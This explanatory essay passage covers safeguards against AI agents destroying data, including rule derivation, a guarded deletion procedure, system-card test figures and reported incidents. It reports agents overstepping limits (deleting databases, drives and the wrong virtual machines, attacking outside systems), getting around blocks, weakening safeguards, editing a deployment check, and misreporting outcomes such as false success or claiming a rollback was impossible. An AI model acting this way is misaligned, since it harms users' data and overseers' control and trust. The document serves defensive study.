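Someone still has to decide which rules the guard should enforce. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose deriving them through System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method used in aviation. The developer lists the people the agent could affect, what each of them values, and how they could lose it. The next steps are to find the behaviour that would cause each loss, decide which losses are worth preventing, and turn those decisions into rules about tool calls.

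Their example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. There is no attacker and each tool works as intended, but combining the tools causes harm.

Applied to the disk-cleaning agent, the method might give these results:

| Person | Possible loss | Rule |
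|---|---|---|
| The disk's owner | The only copy of a thesis | Copy every file before deleting it |
| A colleague who uses the same disk | Measurements that the owner had no right to delete | Delete only the owner's files |
| A customer who asked for erasure | Privacy, if the record survives in a backup | Do not copy files on the erasure list |

The first and third rules conflict, and it is better to find this while reviewing the written rules than after the agent has copied the customer's record. The developer can then give the erasure list priority.

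Doshi and colleagues sort rules into four groups: those that always block an action, those that require one, those that let one go ahead automatically, and those that require a person's confirmation. For the disk, the guard could block deletions outside one folder, require a copy before other deletions, let the agent clear a known cache, and ask for confirmation before the agent deletes the only copy of a file.

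Enforcing a required action may need a monitor that can insert it. For example, one rule says that an email to every participant must directly follow each calendar change. If the agent changes an event and then finishes without sending the emails, a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce the rule.

The guard needs reliable information about each tool to apply such rules. One proposal would make MCP require three labels that state what a tool can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. A separate program would read the labels and check each call before it runs. The proposed capability labels include "read-only", "read-write" and "execute". A guard on deletion would need a finer distinction, because "read-write" covers both adding a file and deleting one. The "execute" label is even less informative, since a shell can do almost anything. This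 is one reason to give a disk-cleaning agent a few specific tools and no shell. The proposal also focuses on agents with narrow tasks, because it is hard to write precise rules for an agent that can do everything.

The evidence so far comes from a mathematical model of the calendar agent. Doshi and colleagues tested it with Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of actions up to a chosen length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and email the participants. This shows that the rules work within the model, but not that every tool's label is correct or that longer sequences are safe. The researchers still planned to build the program for checking real tool calls.

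### One procedure for a deletion request

The guards from the earlier sections can be combined into a single procedure. It should run in a separate program, under an account that the agent can't use. The agent's own account can read the owner's files but can write only to a scratch folder. To delete anything else, the agent has to send the guard a request, which the guard handles in these steps:

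1. **Find the targets.** Follow links, expand wildcards once and list the real files. Refuse the request if any of them is outside the permitted folders.
2. **Check the reading.** Record each file's version and hash. Refuse if the agent hasn't read that version, except for types of file that the owner has exempted.
3. **Sort the files.** Use the owner's lists to identify files that a program can regenerate and files that must be erased without a copy. Treat everything else as valuable.
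4. **Apply the limits.** Check the number, value and rate of deletions, and refuse any that exceed the limits.
5. **Copy the valuable files.** Put them in separate storage that the agent can't change. Refuse if the storage doesn't confirm a matching, durable copy.
6. **Request approval where necessary.** If the owner wants to delete a file that can't be copied, state in the request that it is the only copy. Treat silence as a refusal.
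7. **Log the request.** Record the files, their versions, the location of the copies and any approval.
8. **Move the files to a holding folder.** Compare their hashes with those from step 2. If a file has changed, put it back without overwriting anything that now has its name, and refuse to delete it.
9. **Delete after a waiting period.** Remove the held files, log the result and tell the agent which files are gone and which remain.

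Step 8 uses a holding folder because `rm` can't check a file's version. Moving a file within the same disk removes its old name in a single operation, and the guard can then compare the hash without risking the contents. A program that already has the file open may still write to it, which is one reason for the waiting period. Until step 9, the agent has to count the files as pending when it measures its progress.

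| Request or event | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete `paper.tex`, last archived in March | Step 5 copies the current version, then the deletion goes ahead |
| Delete everything in `cache`, which links to family photographs | Step 1 refuses because the photographs are outside the permitted folder |
| Run `save`, the disguised delete command from 1999 | The operating system refuses because the agent's account can't remove the files |
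| The owner saves new pages after the agent has read the draft | Step 2 or step 8 detects the change and the draft stays |
| The backup server is down | Step 5 refuses and every valuable file stays |

The procedure still depends on the owner's lists, so a thesis saved in a cache folder would again have no copy.

### When a check cannot run

A check that crashes, times out or returns unreadable output should count as a refusal, which engineers call failing closed. A system that fails open lets the action through instead.

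*When an Agent Deletes Itself* (Bob, 2026), a post published under a coding agent's name on its own blog, describes a guard with this fault. In March 2026 Bob mistakenly committed 11,632 file deletions to its git repository. A program that ran checks before each commit had caused git to mark files as deleted while they were still on the disk. Bob included those deletions in its commit, and the check for large commits didn't stop it.

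The investigation also found that the script skipped every check and reported success if the program that ran the checks was missing. This doesn't seem to have caused the accident, but it meant that an incomplete installation had no protection. The agent's human maintainer restored the shared repository, but the agent's next session uploaded the bad commit again and he had to restore it a second time. No data were permanently lost.

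The repaired guard has three checks. The first now runs even if the other program is missing, but its published code ignores deletions of files that are still on the disk, so this check alone would apparently have let the same commit through. The second inspects each commit before the agent uploads it and blocks any that deletes more than 50 files. It would have caught the mistake because it checks the commit's effect on the repository. The third blocks an upload if someone has deliberately reset the shared repository.

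All three run on the agent's own machine. The mass-deletion and reset checks each have an override setting, and the reset check's error message includes the command for using it. This may be convenient for a person, but an agent trying to finish its task can also run the command. A rule on the server would be harder for the agent to bypass, provided the agent's credential can't change the rule.

*Parallax* is designed to fail closed, and it blocks an action if a check crashes. But if the user hasn't installed the classifier, the engine relies on its patterns alone and logs one warning. To test isolation at each launch, the first process tries to write a file, read a known file and make a forbidden network connection. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start.

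Failing closed costs some legitimate deletions. If the procedure depends on k independent services, each available a share a of the time, the share of requests it has to refuse because of an outage is

1 − aᵏ

With five services that each work 99% of the time, that is about 5%. The agent can usually try again later.

Failing open costs files. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that an agent makes 1,000 deletions, 2% of them mistaken, and that an independent copy reduces the expected loss to 0.2 files. If the backup server is down 1% of the time and the guard lets deletions through anyway, the expected loss rises by

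1,000 × 2% × 1% = 0.2 files

This doubles the losses to avoid postponing about ten deletions.

When a guard refuses an action, it should report which check failed so the agent can do other work in the meantime, such as clearing the caches the owner has exempted from copying.

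## How often agents destroy data, and which guards would have helped

A guard's value depends on how often an agent would destroy something without it. AI companies publish some figures on this in system cards, which report their tests of new models. These tests put the model in artificial situations, often built to provoke mistakes, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how many files an agent will delete in a year.

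### Tests of overwriting and deletion

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a coding agent preserves a user's work. The testers give the agent a difficult task and put the user's changes and data in its way. One score measures how well the agent avoids overwriting them. The other also requires it to complete the task correctly, because an agent that did nothing would get full marks on the first.

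| Model | Left the user's data intact | Also completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three newer models, failed to protect the data 17% of the time, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because OpenAI used to give its models extra instructions to be cautious in this test and trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. Even the best models met both requirements less than half the time.

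A version check would stop an agent from overwriting changes it hasn't read, but not from overwriting changes it has read and decided are in the way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a broader test in simulated workplaces, where the agent uses email, messaging, project management and sales software. Ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions create many chances for error, but each task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval.

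| Model | Destructive actions, no policy | Destructive actions, with policy | All unintended outcomes, no policy | All unintended outcomes, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.4% | 0.0% | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.4% | 0.0% | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 0.0% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Destructive actions were among the rarer failures. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions, for example, was 38.0% without the policy and 7.4% with it.

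The three older models took no destructive actions when they had the policy, even though it is only an instruction, which an agent can ignore. This is good evidence that instructions are worth writing, but weaker evidence that they are enough, because the rates were already low without the policy and OpenAI does not give the number of runs. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20.

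Anthropic's results also depend heavily on the test. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time on a test of destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. Another test, set in Claude Code, used prefilling, in which the testers supply the beginning of the model's output. In that test, Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40–48%.

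Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. It also refused fewer legitimate requests, so it didn't become safer just by doing less. But Anthropic rates the later Mythos 5 as slightly worse behaved than Mythos Preview, and says Mythos 5 still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

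### From test scores to everyday work

To get closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had each model redo that turn while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring program graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

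GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). If each task carries the same independent risk, a team that runs 1,000 tasks has about a 47% chance of at least one such flag with Astra and about a 74% chance with Sol.

These figures cover more than data loss. Grade 3 also includes switching off monitoring and uploading private data, and none of the four examples that OpenAI published for Astra involves a deletion. Searching for credentials, however, became more common in Astra. This exception is worrying because the PocketOS agent deleted the database with a token it had found in an unrelated file.

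Another limit of the simulation is that each model redid only the last turn, so the results don't show how it would have handled the earlier steps. OpenAI also warns that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside users.

A model may also behave better if it suspects a test. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% for the original runs. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This only partly addresses the concern, because a model could suspect a test without writing so.

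*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is much smaller in realistic settings than in tests that resemble one of OpenAI's security incidents. It estimates a two- to threefold gap in realistic settings. The results of the simulated staff tasks and of the workplace test with the confirmation policy are consistent with that estimate. But in the workplace test without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol had more than five times as many unintended outcomes as Astra.

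Failure rates also leave out the size of the loss, so a deleted scratch file counts as much as a deleted thesis.

### Whether agents ask, and what they do when the answer is no

An approval guard that relies on the agent to ask for confirmation fails whenever the agent doesn't ask. OpenAI tested whether its models request confirmation when a policy requires it. The GPT-5.6 models scored 98–100% for financial transactions, 98–99% for high-stakes messages and 93–94% for other actions. The score for other actions has hardly changed since GPT-5.2, which scored 94%. If the score is the share of required confirmations that the agent requests, an agent that scores 93% skips about one in 14. OpenAI also checks whether agents avoid tasks by asking for permission they don't need.

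Asking for permission is not a safeguard if the agent treats any reply as approval. The Astra card reports tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which put the model in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it could attack systems outside the exercise. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A guard should therefore collect the approval itself and check that it came from a person.

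In the same exercises, Astra attacked outside systems in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Even the lower rate is too high for an agent that can destroy the only copy of a company's records.

OpenAI also tested what agents do after a guard blocks a command. Its coding agent Codex has a guard called Auto-review, which uses a second model to judge some of the agent's commands and can block them. Each test began just after a refusal, which included an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. GPT-5.6 Sol disobeyed in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, usually by retrying much the same command. In 0.3%, it exploited gaps in a badly configured guard, while Astra made no such attempts.

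When the obstacle was part of the environment, such as an "access denied" error, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the other safeguards that might have stopped the agent. Still, an agent that tries to get around refusals is likely to find any route to a file that the guard doesn't block.

An agent can also weaken a guard during ordinary work. In one of the simulated staff tasks, a user asked Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour and repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and switched off approval for individual actions. In another task, Astra found a safeguard that allowed only the main branch of the code to be deployed, and edited the script to make an exception.

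### What guards cost in trials

The workplace test compares agents with and without a written policy, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the agents finished in each condition, how often they stopped to ask, or how much time the asking added. An agent that asked about everything would therefore look very safe in OpenAI's table, even if it finished few tasks.

Some trials from earlier sections do report how much the guards hindered or slowed agents. Cordon caused no measurable loss of success on harmless work, and database locks added almost no time, but the monitoring model that Zhuang and colleagues tried nearly halved GPT-5.4's completion rate. None of these trials included a person who had to stop other work to answer a request.

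### Three reported accidents

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent on Replit, an online service for building software, had deleted his production database. He had told it not to touch anything because of a code freeze, when nobody may change the program. According to Vanlightly in *Remediation*, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and the data were gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got his data back. Replit's chief executive apologised, according to the headline of *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, so the deletion itself is well confirmed.

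A year later, a developer let Claude Opus 5 work directly on his website's live database. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command from Prisma, a program that manages a database's structure. This command can use a shadow database, a scratch copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

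Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an outdated set of instructions. The site lost its user records, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old instructions didn't include them. The agent noticed and reported the damage. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild and refill the site. The account relies on his own post, although the technical explanation is plausible.

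Antipov recommends dry runs and a preview of changes before such commands. This is generally sound advice, but `diff` normally means a comparison, so a person could easily have mistaken this command for the preview. A guard that looked only for words such as "delete" or "drop" would also have missed it, whereas a read-only account on the live database would have blocked it.

The third case may not involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats the claim by the newspaper's sources that several hundred days of work were lost. The raw footage survived, so editors can re-edit the season, but the broadcaster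 TV4 postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

TV4's account changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing of any AI involvement. Its programme director then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 said its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details private.

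Giving an agent too much access would also be a human error, but TV4's last statement rules out AI more plainly than a mention of human error would. Only anonymous sources have claimed that an agent was involved, so the case shouldn't count as an agent accident without better evidence. Nobody disputes that it was a backup failure.

### Smaller cases

Vanlightly also describes a user who asked Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent acted as if it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to the folder that didn't exist. The computer probably treated the missing folder's name as a file name, so each file would have overwritten the one before. The agent then saw that the old folder was empty and reported success. The user has since deleted his post.

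When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the folder it mistakenly believed it had created. Replit's agent made the opposite mistake, saying that data could not be recovered when it could. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to rely on people and systems outside the agent, because the false belief that caused the damage can also interfere with the repair.

Tom's Hardware's *Google's Agentic AI wipes user's entire HDD without permission in catastrophic failure* reports a case similar to the disk-cleaning example. A developer using Google's coding program Antigravity wanted to clear a cache, and the agent deleted his entire D drive. He published a post and a video about it.

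The best-documented of these smaller cases comes from OpenAI, which published its internal monitor's summary. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. The agent couldn't find them under the names the user gave, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

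### The accidents against the guards

The ratings in the table below are judgements made after the fact. "Prevents" means that a well-built guard of that kind would probably have stopped the loss, and "reduces" means that it would have limited the loss or made it recoverable. "Failed" means that some form of the guard was present but didn't protect the data. "Doubtful" means that the guard might easily have let the action through.

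| Accident | Read | Copy | Undo | Limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, live database | Doubtful | Reduces | Worked | Prevents | Prevents |
| Gemini CLI, user's files | Prevents | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Doubtful |
| Antigravity, whole drive | Prevents | Reduces | Reduces | Prevents | Prevents |
| PocketOS, live database | Prevents | Failed | Failed | Prevents | Prevents |
| OpenAI, wrong virtual machines | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Prevents | Failed |
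| Claude Opus 5, live database | Doubtful | Partly worked | Reduces | Prevents | Doubtful |
| The 48,000-file report | Failed | Reduces | Failed | Prevents | Doubtful |
| Swedish television season | Unknown | Failed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"Read" here includes checking what a command will affect. In the Gemini CLI case, the agent only needed to confirm that the new folder existed. In the 48,000-file case, the script did check for links but missed the relevant kind. Reading the live database might not have helped Claude Opus 5, because what the command did with the database was the danger.

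Requiring approval might not have helped where the request would have looked harmless, since most people would approve moving some files or comparing two database structures. In the virtual machine case, the user had approved deleting three named machines, and the agent applied that approval to different targets. Tying the approval to those three machines would have prevented this.

Limits would have prevented six of the seven losses attributed to agents, more than any other guard in the table. Hindsight makes them look better than they are, because once a loss is known, anyone can choose a limit that would have protected the data. Before the accident, the owner has to guess which limit will matter without blocking the work. The developer who connected Claude Opus 5 to his live database wanted it to fix the content there, so a read-only account would have prevented the accident but also blocked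 part of the job.

Five of the eight victims had a backup, a version history or a rollback function. Lemkin's rollback worked, and PocketOS eventually got its data back. The website's backups restored only part of what it lost. The other two copies were useless because the script had deleted the git history along with the files, and Mastiff's backup had failed. An owner who already has backups may gain more from testing them and moving one out of the agent's reach than from adding another backup.

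These cases are a biased sample. Deletions that a guard blocks or a backup reverses within a minute don't make the news, so the table makes guards look less effective than they are. It also favours accidents with a famous victim, a large number or an agent that apologises. The television story may have spread so widely because an AI's involvement makes a better headline than a failed backup. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident over the same period, so we can't estimate the accident rate from these eight cases.

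An owner can collect better figures from their own guard's log. Suppose the guard refused 60 deletions over 4,000 tasks, and a reviewer finds that six of them would have destroyed something valuable. The guard then prevented a loss in about one task in 670, and made 54 unnecessary refusals. To find harmful deletions that the guard allowed, the owner also has to review a random sample of the allowed deletions.
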